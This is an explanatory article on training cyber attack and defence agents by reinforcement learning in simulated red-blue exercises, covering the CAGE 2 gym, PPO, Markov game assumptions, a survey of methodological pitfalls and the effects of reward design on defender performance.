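# Training cyber attack and defence agents by reinforcement learning in repeated red-blue exercises

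## What a red-blue training loop is

Red-blue training develops security software by trial and error. One program, the red agent, attacks a computer network, and another, the blue agent, defends it. The names come from exercises between human teams. A scorer turns what happened into numbers, and a learning algorithm adjusts one or both agents to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The contest then repeats thousands or millions of times. The learning method is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards instead of copying correct answers from labelled examples.

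### The human exercise

Defence Cyber Marvel, an annual exercise run by the British Army Cyber Association, is an example of what the automated version imitates. According to the UK Government's *UK to lead multinational cyber defence exercise from Singapore* (2026), the 2026 exercise brought together more than 2,500 people from 29 countries in 36 teams, with a central command point controlling both the red and blue sides. Blue teams protect their networks, red teams try to break in, and a third group, the White Team, referees. The referees' score depends on whether systems stayed available and whether the team detected attacks, reported incidents and restored what it lost, according to Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, an account by a supplier of the blue teams' monitoring software.

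Improving one of the four items can worsen another. For example, a team that unplugs every server is very hard to attack but has no availability. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight each item gets, and that decision can change which team wins.

The rules of an exercise matter as much as its scoring. Garside explains that the organisers ran his company's protection software in a mode that raises alerts but blocks nothing, and switched off its memory scanning because it would have caught most of the red teams' implants and spoiled the exercise. Blue teams got the full product only towards the end, after red had a strong foothold. This is sensible for training people, since everyone involved knows about the handicap, but a program that learns only from such exercises has no other experience to correct for it.

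### The loop, step by step

People can play one such exercise in a week. A learning program needs far more than one. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, put the requirement at thousands to millions of rounds, each starting from a known state, running to its end and then resetting. Nobody can rebuild a real network that often, so the training happens in a cyber gym, a simulated network in which both agents act and a program keeps score. One pass through the loop goes like this:

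1. The gym sets up the network: which machines exist, how they connect, and where red starts. Designers often add some randomness here.
2. Each agent receives an observation, meaning whatever it can see of the network at that moment, and picks an action. Red might scan a machine or exploit a weakness in it. Blue might inspect a machine, or wipe it and restore a clean copy.
3. The gym works out the consequences and gives each learning agent a reward, which is a single number.
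4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the exercise reaches a step limit or a finishing condition. One complete exercise is an episode.
5. After a batch of experience the learning algorithm updates blue, red or both, and the gym resets.

Step 3 requires a choice about which side acts first. Real attackers and defenders can act at any time, but a simulator that runs in discrete time steps has to process one side's action before the other's, usually red's. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that red can therefore seize a machine and blue can take it back within the same time step, and neither the reward nor the next observation will show that anything happened.

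Step 5 doesn't specify which side learns. In the simplest and most common arrangement, only blue learns, against a red agent that follows a fixed script. In *Trident* (2026), only red learns, and it trains to beat existing defenders. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) presents a gym built on a formal language for describing attacks, and reports training each side in turn. Both trained agents beat hand-written baselines, but the defender did considerably worse when the researchers set the two against each other. They suggest adding the trained attacker to the defender's pool of training opponents. Both sides can also learn at once, as in *GPT-Red* (2026), where an attacking language model trains alongside several defending ones.

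Training a red agent is risky because a good one is an attack tool. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) listed as an open question whether defenders need to train against attackers that learn. If they do, the report wanted tight controls on the spread of such agents.

### Policy, return and discount

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes. Formally, a policy π maps a state of the computer network to a probability for each available action. In the same state, for example, a defender can have a 70% chance of restoring a server and a 30% chance of inspecting it. The policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing its weights. It normally has to work from a partial view of the state.

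The return is what the agent tries to maximise: the sum of its rewards over an episode. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response*, define it as a plain sum. Most training code shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. This looks like a technicality and isn't one, because intrusions unfold slowly. With γ = 0.99, the loss of a server 50 steps from now counts for about 61% of its full weight in today's decision. With γ = 0.9 it counts for about half of one percent, and a blue agent would have next to no reason to lay a trap early that pays off late.

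The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from it if the agent keeps following its policy. When two agents share the network, each has its own policy and rewards, and what happens next depends on both their actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024) calls this a Markov game, which is the standard name. If one agent's policy is frozen, the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which is why so much of the work freezes one side.

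### How the policy changes

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. After the agent plays, they change the network's weights so that actions followed by good returns become more probable and those followed by bad returns become less probable.

The dominant version in this field is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017. The agent plays a batch of steps with its current policy, while a second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. An action's advantage is the return that followed it minus that estimate. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but an action's results stop driving this change once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if the old policy chose an action 10% of the time,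 the action's own good results stop raising its probability once it reaches 12%, until the agent has played a fresh batch.

Training limits how much each update can change the policy because a batch of games is a noisy sample. Without this limit, one lucky run can make the policy worse, and the next batch is then generated by that worse policy.

### CAGE Challenge 2

Much of the evidence on small agents comes from one gym. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, runs public competitions for autonomous defenders called CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation). The second competition, CAGE Challenge 2 (CAGE 2), came out in April 2022, according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* page. It runs on a simulator called CybORG.

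The setting is a manufacturing plant with 13 machines (hosts) in three subnets, which are segments of the network separated by firewalls. The user subnet has five ordinary hosts. The enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own host. The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which keeps the plant running and is red's target. To get from the user subnet to the operational subnet, red must first take over a machine in the enterprise subnet. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), red begins every episode with full control of one user host. Blue can never remove red from the network completely, so it can only contain it.

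Blue sees 52 bits, four per host. As Nyberg and Johnson explain, two of the four encode what kind of activity the gym has observed on the host, such as a scan or an exploit, and two encode how much access red has. Blue then chooses among 145 actions. Two of these need no target: Sleep and Monitor, both of which in effect do nothing. The other 143 are eleven commands for each of the 13 hosts:

- Analyse looks for signs of an intruder.
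- Remove throws red out, but only if red has not yet reached the higher of two levels of control.
- Restore throws red out in every case, at a price.
- Eight kinds of decoy put fake services on a host, which red always fails to exploit.

Blue can only lose points, so its highest possible score is zero. It loses points when red holds a host, with a larger penalty for more important hosts, and each time it uses Restore. The game has no end condition, so the organisers stopped it after 30, 50 or 100 steps. They averaged blue's scores over 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and game length.

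CAGE 2 has three scripted attackers, one of which, Sleep, does nothing. B-line has prior knowledge of the network and follows a fixed list of hosts along the shortest path to the operational server. Meander lacks this knowledge and sweeps the network, trying to take every host in one subnet before it moves to the next. Researchers still use B-line and Meander. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes both, along with a later variant that starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps. Two scripts are a small sample of attackers, so a blue agent can learn to counter their specific patterns without learning to defend against other attacks.

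Two other gyms come up often. Yawning Titan is more abstract than CAGE 2. It represents the network as a graph of connected nodes, and blue tries to keep the number of compromised nodes low. CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, is mainly for training red, which learns to spread from machine to machine through planted vulnerabilities.

### Two families of agent

The agents trained in these gyms are tiny by current standards. In a typical example, *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses PPO to train a policy network and a critic, each with two hidden layers of 256 units, in a version of CAGE 2. Training lasts 500,000 steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps each, with a discount factor of 0.99. With the standard 52 inputs and 145 outputs, such a policy has about 117,000 adjustable weights. These start at random values, so the policy learns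 all its behaviour towards servers and intruders during those games.

The main advantage of small agents for research is that they take little enough compute to train many times. Bates and colleagues trained every configuration in their study 25 times, for between half a million and 2.5 million steps a run, so they could report how much the outcome varied between runs. But small agents are rigid, because each input bit stands for a particular fact about a particular host. If a fourteenth host is added, the standard neural network no longer fits. It needs new inputs, new outputs and, as Oesch and colleagues note, usually a complete retraining.

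The second family starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about networks and software from text. The model reads a description of the situation, writes a command or calls a tool, reads the output and continues. Its actions are strings of text, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of 145 actions. The last step is to fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning, when it can already do some of the job.

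The reward usually comes from an automatic check. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program decides whether the answer is correct, without a human judge or a learned model of human judgement. Capture-the-flag puzzles suit this method well because the player proves success by producing a hidden string. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) fine-tuned a tool-using model on cryptographic puzzles generated by a program, which could supply as many checkable tasks as needed.

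PPO works for language models too, but training a critic for a large model takes a lot of compute. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. As *Mastermind* (2026) explains, it instead compares rewards within a group of sampled attempts. Suppose a model tries one task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The group average is 0.25, so the algorithm makes the two successful attempts more likely and the six failures less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task, which is a problem when tasks are hard.

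Much of the language-model work covers only half of a red-blue loop, because a capture-the-flag puzzle has no defender who responds. *Trident* combines the families by training a language model to attack gym-trained defenders. The model, which has 7 billion parameters and is about 60,000 times the size of the small policy above, cut the defenders' scores drastically.

### Why defenders want such agents now

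The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that cyber attacks are growing in scale, speed and sophistication, and that frontier AI is accelerating the trend. In response, it has proposed a national system called Cyber Shield. According to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, red agents would identify weaknesses and blue agents would defend against threats in real time. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC imagines the agents doing this without necessarily needing a person to intervene. The requirements in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* include AI that is reliable and explainable enough for live systems, and agents that stay under each organisation's control. Cyber Shield does not exist yet, and when Lohn and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, they found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use.

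On the NCSC's account, defenders are held back more by organisational politics than by the learning. Dave Chismon's September 2026 post for the NCSC, *One does not simply defend agentically*, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker needs a working exploit and a way to avoid detection, while a defender has to act on systems that a business depends on and persuade the people who run them that the action won't break anything. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports Chismon's advice to estimate how risky each defensive action is and automate the least risky first. Often those are actions that advise a human and leave the system alone. He adds that proving a "low risk" action really is low risk still needs research.

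In CAGE 2, blue may wipe and restore any host it defends, including the operational server, at any time and without approval. A single fixed penalty represents all the disruption this causes to the business. An agent trained under this rule can learn to use Restore sparingly, but not which servers people would have forbidden it to touch.

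## Where standard reinforcement learning practice applies and where it fails

Reinforcement learning normally models a learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), and its standard experimental practices suit that model. Both work reasonably well for a defender that trains against a fixed attack script, but less well when the red agent also learns or when the trained agent is used outside its training environment.

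### The Markov decision process

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of deep reinforcement learning in security, define an MDP by five parts, (S, A, R, T, γ):

- S is the set of states the network can be in.
- A is the set of actions the agent can choose.
- R gives the reward for taking an action in a state.
- T gives the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action.
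- γ is the discount factor.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The model assumes that the transition function T stays fixed, so experience from early in training still describes the network later. It also assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next, however the network reached that state. The reward has to express the goal, because the agent pursues nothing else.

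Unlike chess, network defence needs more than minor changes to fit this model. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main obstacle. The paper, which grew out of a workshop with 25 specialists from academia, industry and government, argues that turning a defence problem into a well-posed learning task is harder and more important than choosing the learning algorithm.

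### Adding the opponent

The two-player version of the model is the Markov game. It is partially observable if each side sees only part of the state, and some researchers then call it a partially observable stochastic game. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses this version to represent an attacker and a defender on a company network. If blue takes action a and red takes action b in state s, the next state is s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b).

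Lanier and Vorobeychik also choose to make the game zero-sum, so red gains exactly what blue loses. This doesn't suit every exercise. In CAGE 2, blue receives a penalty whenever it restores a machine, but an intruder who wants to steal data gains nothing from that downtime.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes two simpler special cases of this model. The game is an ordinary stochastic game if both players see the full state, and a repeated game, like many rounds of rock-paper-scissors, if there is only one state.

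Most research on cyber defence avoids the two-player game by treating red as part of the network. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* does this explicitly. If red follows a fixed policy π, blue faces the transition probabilities

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over red's actions b. These probabilities don't change during training, which is why freezing red leaves blue with a single-agent problem. If red's script keeps a memory, such as a list of hosts it has visited, that memory counts as part of the state. If red picks one of several scripts at the start of an episode, so does the pick.

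Blue can't see any of this directly, so its problem is strictly a partially observable MDP (POMDP). A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state.

### How a small network breaks the assumptions

In one example, a network has one laptop and one server. Red controls the laptop and is trying to take over the server. In each time step, red either attacks the server, which succeeds half the time, or waits. Blue either restores a machine or waits.

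Suppose red's script attacks in 80% of time steps. If blue waits, the server falls with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and blue can learn this from experience. Now suppose red also learns, finds that waiting more often works better, and attacks in only 20% of time steps. The same blue action in the same state now leads to a fall with probability 0.1. Blue's estimate of the danger of waiting is out of date, although nothing blue can see has changed.

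The dynamics that an agent faces change while it learns, a problem called non-stationarity. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) calls it the moving target problem and points out that when several learners update their policies in parallel, the environment stops being Markovian for each of them. The paper is discussing teams of cooperating blue agents, but an opponent that learns causes the same problem and has an incentive to make it worse.

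Suppose red copied the server's password before blue restored the laptop. Both machines now look clean, just as they would if red had left without the password, but the server is in much more danger. The true state, which includes what red knows, still satisfies the Markov property, but blue's observation doesn't. A policy that uses only the current observation has to act the same way in both cases.

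Blue can do better if it remembers. Say red steals the password in 30% of such intrusions. An odd login then appears on the server half the time if red has the password, and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After one odd login, the probability that red has the password is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.81

A defender that has forgotten the intrusion on the laptop can't work this out. McFadden and colleagues recommend giving the policy several recent observations at once, or using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* tries to infer red's policy from blue's own observations and actions. But the 30% in this calculation depends on red's habits, so it can become wrong if red is also learning.

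Network defence also has no final win, unlike chess, so designers have to assign rewards to states and decide when the exercise ends, and the two choices interact. In MiniCAGE, a lightweight version of CAGE 2, blue loses 0.1 points per time step for each compromised user machine and 1 point for each Restore. Leaving aside the risk that red spreads, restoring a user machine improves blue's score only if more than ten steps remain. In a 30-step exercise, blue should therefore stop restoring user machines around step 20, which would be negligent on a real network. The standard 52-bit observation doesn't include the time step, so blue can't tell when it has reached step 20.

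Some intruders gain access months or years before they strike. Hicks and colleagues therefore want designers to justify their choice of episode length instead of defaulting to a fixed one. One alternative they cite treats defence as an optimal stopping problem, in which blue repeatedly chooses whether to continue or intervene.

Forcing simultaneous actions into turns also changes the transition function T. If red attacks a server in the same step that blue restores it, the server ends the step clean if red moves first, but red may control it if blue moves first. Either order gives a valid MDP once red's policy is fixed, but the difference between them comes from the simulator, not the network. McFadden and colleagues found that changing the order at test time can badly hurt a trained defender's performance.

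Real actions, such as a scan and a full restore, may take very different amounts of time, but the discount factor treats every step as equally long. Hicks and colleagues point to R3ACE, a continuous-time simulator, as a better approach, though its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

Some security tasks fit the standard model much better. A capture-the-flag puzzle ends when the agent finds the flag, and it usually has no defender. A language-model agent also has a memory that a small policy with 52 inputs lacks, because its input includes its earlier commands and their results, as long as they fit. Standard practice therefore applies fairly directly to these tasks, at least when there is no defender.

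### A survey of 66 papers

"SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of survey common in security research. McFadden and colleagues began with 1,603 papers and narrowed them to 66, published between 2018 and 2025, that appeared at a leading venue or attracted many citations. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 pitfalls and marked each pitfall as present, partly present or absent. They agreed on 81.5% of the marks and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder mark when the evidence was ambiguous. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8.

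| Stage | Pitfall | Papers: present | Papers: partly present | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Incomplete description of the MDP | 4 | 35 | 59.1% |
| Modelling | Faulty modelling of the task | 17 | 6 | 34.9% |
| Modelling | No adequate remedy for partial observability | 20 | 20 | 60.6% |
| Training | Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | 68.2% |
| Training | No adequate analysis of variance across runs | 38 | 6 | 66.7% |
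| Training | No clear evidence of convergence | 28 | 19 | 71.2% |
| Evaluation | Weak case for using reinforcement learning at all | 8 | 21 | 43.9% |
| Evaluation | Unclear whether gains come from the learned policy | 15 | 18 | 50.0% |
| Evaluation | Overly simple environment | 12 | 15 | 40.9% |
| Deployment | Assumptions that fail in practice | 10 | 9 | 28.8% |
| Deployment | No adequate remedy for non-stationarity | 23 | 13 | 54.5% |

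The average of 5.8 pitfalls per paper counts partial cases the same as full ones. Counting only the pitfalls that were fully present gives about three. The difference is largest for incomplete descriptions of the MDP, where 35 of the 39 papers left out only part of what a reader would need.

The survey covers red-blue training only indirectly. McFadden and colleagues excluded multi-agent reinforcement learning as a separate field, so their figures describe agents that mostly face fixed opponents. When both sides learn, every experiment has to deal with non-stationarity. Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, and six are about penetration testing, which means attacking a network with permission to find its weaknesses. Intrusion detection and creating inputs that fool a detector account for 15 papers each. McFadden, Foley, Bates and Hicks also co-wrote *Building Better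 Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, so the agreement between the two papers isn't independent confirmation.

To show that these pitfalls matter, McFadden and colleagues reran several published systems with changes. One of them, Link, learns to build inputs that make a vulnerable website run an attacker's script. Link represents its current input with 47 numbers, some of which lump together several kinds of HTML tag. Different inputs can therefore look identical to the agent, as the two clean-looking networks did to blue. They separated the merged features, using 53 numbers instead of 47, and trained each version 20 times. The share of vulnerabilities the agent found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%.

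The better description plausibly helped, but this experiment doesn't establish that it did. The researchers call the improvement significant, yet the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from 59.4% to 90.9% for the original and from 76.7% to 94.0% for the new version. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but a rough calculation from these intervals, treating the two sets of runs as independent, puts the true effect between a loss of 7 percentage points and a gain of 28.

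### Comparing experimental practice

Standard reinforcement learning usually tests an agent in the environment it trained in. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes ideas such as separate training and test sets as "either different or non-existent" in the field. Testing this way is reasonable if the environment is the whole problem, as when designers only want an agent to master a particular maze. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews newer research that tries to produce policies that cope with situations they haven't met.

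Security needs this kind of test because the gym only approximates a real network. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) makes a similar point about simulators learned from data, which are only ever approximately correct and so inevitably differ from the real world. McFadden and colleagues trained SQIRL, an agent that looks for places where text entered into a website can run as commands on its database. They trained one version on a mix of sites that filter their input and sites that don't, and the other only on unfiltered sites. Both found about 89% of the flaws when tested without filtering. With filtering, the first found 41.1% and the second 29.8%. Testing only without filtering would have overestimated both versions and missed the difference between them.

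The number of training runs matters because the same algorithm can produce very different agents, depending on random starting weights and experience. In one example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task go badly wrong. A set of ten runs has a roughly 60% chance of including none of these bad runs, and missing them makes the algorithm look better and more reliable than it is. About 20 runs were enough to show the spread in performance, and 30 to estimate the average.

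Patterson and colleagues call averaging over three or five runs risky in most cases. McFadden and colleagues accept five runs as a minimum but encourage 20 or 50. If both sides learn, each run also produces a different opponent. This adds another source of variation, which is a reason to prefer the higher numbers.

Poorly tuned baselines can also mislead. Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison in which a newer algorithm had beaten an older one at controlling a simulated running robot. Once they had tuned the older algorithm properly, it was competitive and probably better when neither algorithm began with random exploration.

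Security experiments also need a baseline that acts at random. When McFadden and colleagues tested agents that disguise malware from a detector, choosing actions at random achieved a large part of the trained agents' performance, so much of that performance came from the available actions rather than from training. Hand-written rules are another useful baseline, and are sometimes better to deploy than a trained agent. Mavroudis and colleagues advise against using machine learning where an expert can easily spell out the steps to a solution.

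A policy has converged when it has settled, whether or not it is any good. The usual evidence is a learning curve, a plot of return against training time, that has stayed flat for a long stretch. McFadden and colleagues trained PPO defenders in MiniCAGE for 2.5 million steps under four settings. Two curves levelled off between 2 and 2.5 million steps. The other two, with a changed learning rate and a changed discount factor, were still rising, so their final scores depend partly on when the researchers stopped training.

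Time limits can also distort a curve. Patterson and colleagues found that cutting episodes short made one algorithm look better and more consistent because the limit hid how bad its worst episodes were.

### Convergence when both sides learn

A flat curve is much weaker evidence that training has converged if the opponent is also learning. Red and blue may be improving at the same rate, so neither score changes, or they may be cycling through the same strategies.

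Suppose blue can guard one of two servers, and red attacks one and succeeds if it is unguarded. If blue always guards server A, red learns to attack B. Blue then moves to B, red goes back to A, and the cycle continues. Scores averaged over a long enough period can look stable even though neither policy settles. If blue instead guards each server with probability one half, red succeeds half the time whichever it attacks. If red also chooses each server with probability one half, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its policy alone.

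Exploitability measures the difference that does not appear in the curve. It is how much a policy loses, relative to the value of the game, against its strongest opponent. The value here is a 50% success rate for red. If blue always guards A, the strongest opponent succeeds every time, so blue's exploitability is 0.5. Random guarding has an exploitability of zero. In a cyber gym, researchers can estimate exploitability by freezing the blue agent and training a new red agent against it. This estimate is a lower bound, because training may not find the strongest red agent.

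"Blue has converged" can mean that blue has settled on a good response to one frozen red agent. An ordinary learning curve and a strong baseline can together support that claim. It can also mean that red and blue are close to an equilibrium, which requires evidence of low exploitability on both sides. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but in those games both players see the whole board and the rules never change.

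Some training procedures aim directly for an equilibrium. Double oracle, the method that Lanier and Vorobeychik build on, keeps a list of policies for each side. It computes an equilibrium among the listed policies, finds each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, adds these responses to the lists, and repeats. If the best responses are exact, the procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

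Best responses in a large network game can't be computed exactly. Reinforcement learning only approximates them, so the guarantee no longer holds. Small errors can add up over a long exercise. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if each of a defender's choices is within ε of the best available, its expected return falls short of the optimum by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. Their proof also assumes that the defender can work out the true state from its observations, which the defender in the stolen-password example could not do.

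## Setting the defender's reward

Learning curves and exploitability are both measured in reward, so neither can show that the reward itself is wrong. Before training starts, someone has to choose which outcome to score, whether to penalise the blue agent for its own actions, and how often to give rewards.

### Which outcome to score

The organisers of CAGE 2 give their exact formula in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. At each time step blue receives

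R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i

where h is the number of ordinary hosts that red fully controls, s is the number of servers it fully controls, r is 1 if blue restores a machine in that step, and i is 1 if red disrupts the operational server. The formula leaves out one host because blue can never remove red from the machine where it starts.

The weights are judgements about what matters, and Bates and colleagues point out that some of them are odd. The penalty for losing the operational server is 1 point per step, the same as for an enterprise server, although red then needs only one more action to disrupt the plant. The penalty for losing one of the operational hosts beside it is 0.1, the same as for an ordinary user's machine. If an attacker reached the server through those hosts, blue would receive very little penalty until the attacker was close to disrupting the plant.

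A designer could instead base the reward on whether the network's services keep working. TTCP's goals for CAGE Challenge 4 include keeping public services accessible and, where possible, keeping enterprise servers running. But if only services counted, blue would lose no reward to a quiet intruder until a service was disrupted, so it would have little to learn from early in an attack. Counting compromised machines gives earlier feedback, but it treats every compromise as bad in itself, whatever the machine does.

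The simulator's code must also apply the reward as specified. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty in the original CAGE 2 simulator, and that blue's observations missed some exploits on some hosts. An agent trained on this faulty version had less incentive to defend against exploits that carried no penalty. They released a corrected version together with MiniCAGE.

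### Whether to charge for defensive actions

In CAGE 2, restoring a user host carries a 1-point penalty, the same as leaving it compromised for ten steps, so the defender loses fewer points by ignoring a compromise that lasts nine steps or fewer. With a discount factor of 0.99, ten steps of penalties total only 0.96 points, so restoring is better only if the compromise would otherwise last at least eleven steps.

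This calculation assumes that the host stays clean. Red keeps its permanent foothold in the same subnet, though, and can take the host again. If red comes back after k steps, restoring saves only 0.1k points directly. It may also prevent a worse loss later, because red uses user hosts to reach the servers. Ignoring discounting, restoring the host is worth it only if

0.1k + pL > 1

where p is the amount by which restoring lowers the chance of losing a server and L is the number of points that loss would cost. For example, if red returns after three steps and losing a server would cost 5 points, p has to exceed 14%.

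Blue loses 1 point for each step that an enterprise server is compromised, so restoring one is worth the penalty if it then stays clean for more than one step. These weights encourage blue to defend the servers and leave the user hosts to red. Bates and colleagues argue that this sends a conflicting signal, since red has to go through the user subnet to reach anything important.

Without a penalty for restoring machines, blue has no reason to avoid wiping them constantly, because its score doesn't include the disruption to the people using them. Another option is to limit how many restores blue may use, or to forbid them on particular servers. The designer then doesn't have to decide how many compromised laptops are as bad as one interrupted server.

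### How often to pay

A dense reward gives a new policy something to learn from at almost every step, which helps while its behaviour is still random. However, each term in the formula has to be weighted against the others, as Restore is against a user host, and the designer may not notice what those weights imply. A sparse reward has fewer weights to get wrong, but blue may rarely reach the outcome it scores. *Less is more?* (2025) reports that there are at least 32 cyber gyms and that most, if not all, use dense rewards. It found that two sparse rewards trained better defenders than a typical dense one, but it used only one gym.

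Bates and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with five reward functions. In Yawning Titan, where the network is a graph of nodes, they are:

- **Sparse positive:** +1 for a step if no node is compromised.
- **Sparse negative:** −1 for a step if every node is compromised.
- **Sparse positive-negative:** both of the above.
- **Dense negative:** −1 per compromised node.
- **Complex dense negative:** −1 per compromised node, plus charges for blue's actions.

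The Yawning Titan network was a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. Red entered at a fixed node and spread from there. It attacked in 90% of time steps, and every attack succeeded. Blue could scan the network or restore a node, and in an extended version could also place a decoy. The researchers also tried three turn orders. They trained 25 agents with PPO for every combination, a total of 3,750 agents in this gym, and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

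In MiniCAGE, blue faced only the B-line attacker. The sparse positive reward gave blue +1 if no node was compromised and red was still in the user subnet, and the sparse negative reward gave it −1 if red disrupted the operational server. The standard CAGE 2 reward was the complex dense reward, and there was no simple dense version. Emerson and colleagues had already compared MiniCAGE with CAGE 2 using six pairs of scripted attackers and defenders, and found almost identical scores.

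Despite its name, the sparse positive reward can give points often. It scores only one condition, but a good defender meets that condition at nearly every step. Each episode also starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so even an untrained agent earns something. Bates and colleagues say that this is partly why the reward works, and that it may not hold in other fields.

### A score that doesn't depend on the reward

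Returns under different rewards aren't comparable, so an agent that averages 80 under one formula doesn't necessarily defend better than one that averages −658 under another. Bates and colleagues therefore judged every agent by the number of compromised nodes at each step, which they call the ground truth score.

They count this number twice, once during the step and once at its end, and take the larger value:

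Score = max(compromised during the step, compromised at the end)

Suppose two nodes are already compromised, red takes a third, and blue restores one before the step ends. The count is 3 during the step and 2 at the end, so the score is max(3, 2) = 3, where lower is better. A reward calculated at the end of the step would not count the third compromise.

A defender's return can differ greatly from its ground truth score. When red moves first in Yawning Titan, blue can at best restore whatever red has just taken. Red attacks in 90% of steps, so the best possible ground truth score is 0.9. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward reached that score and received the maximum return of 100, even though red had taken over a node in nine out of ten steps.

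The ground truth score gives a user host the same weight as the operational server, and it ignores the disruption that blue causes by restoring machines. Calculating it also requires knowing every machine that red controls, and this information is available in a simulator but not to a real defender.

### Results in Yawning Titan

The table gives the main results for agents trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over all five network sizes and three turn orders, with decoys available. "Worst 5%" is the average score in the worst 5% of cases, a measure called conditional value at risk.

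| Reward | Yawning Titan: average | Yawning Titan: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: average | MiniCAGE: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: server disruptions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
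| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards that give points for a clean network clearly worked best, mostly because of their results on large networks. With two nodes, all the rewards except sparse negative gave average scores between 0.60 and 0.98, where lower is better. With 50 nodes, the average was 6.58 for sparse positive-negative, 9.75 for sparse positive and 17.78 for dense negative.

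The breakdown by network size lists an average of 8.73 compromised nodes for the complex dense agents in a five-node network, which is impossible. The breakdowns for that reward average about 7.6, which also doesn't match the overall figure of 6.21. The main finding doesn't depend on these errors, because the figures for the simple dense reward are consistent with each other and nearly as bad.

The most informative comparison is between the sparse positive and dense negative rewards. When red moves first, the best policy under both is to restore a compromised node immediately. In the 50-node network, all 25 agents trained with the sparse positive reward found that policy, and none of the 25 trained with the dense negative reward did. The dense negative reward favoured the right policy here, but PPO failed to learn it.

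It is less clear why the dense reward of −1 per compromised node failed, but its sign isn't the explanation. Bates and colleagues found that a dense reward of +1 per clean node did about as badly. They also found that giving 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise worked about as well as giving +1 and 0.

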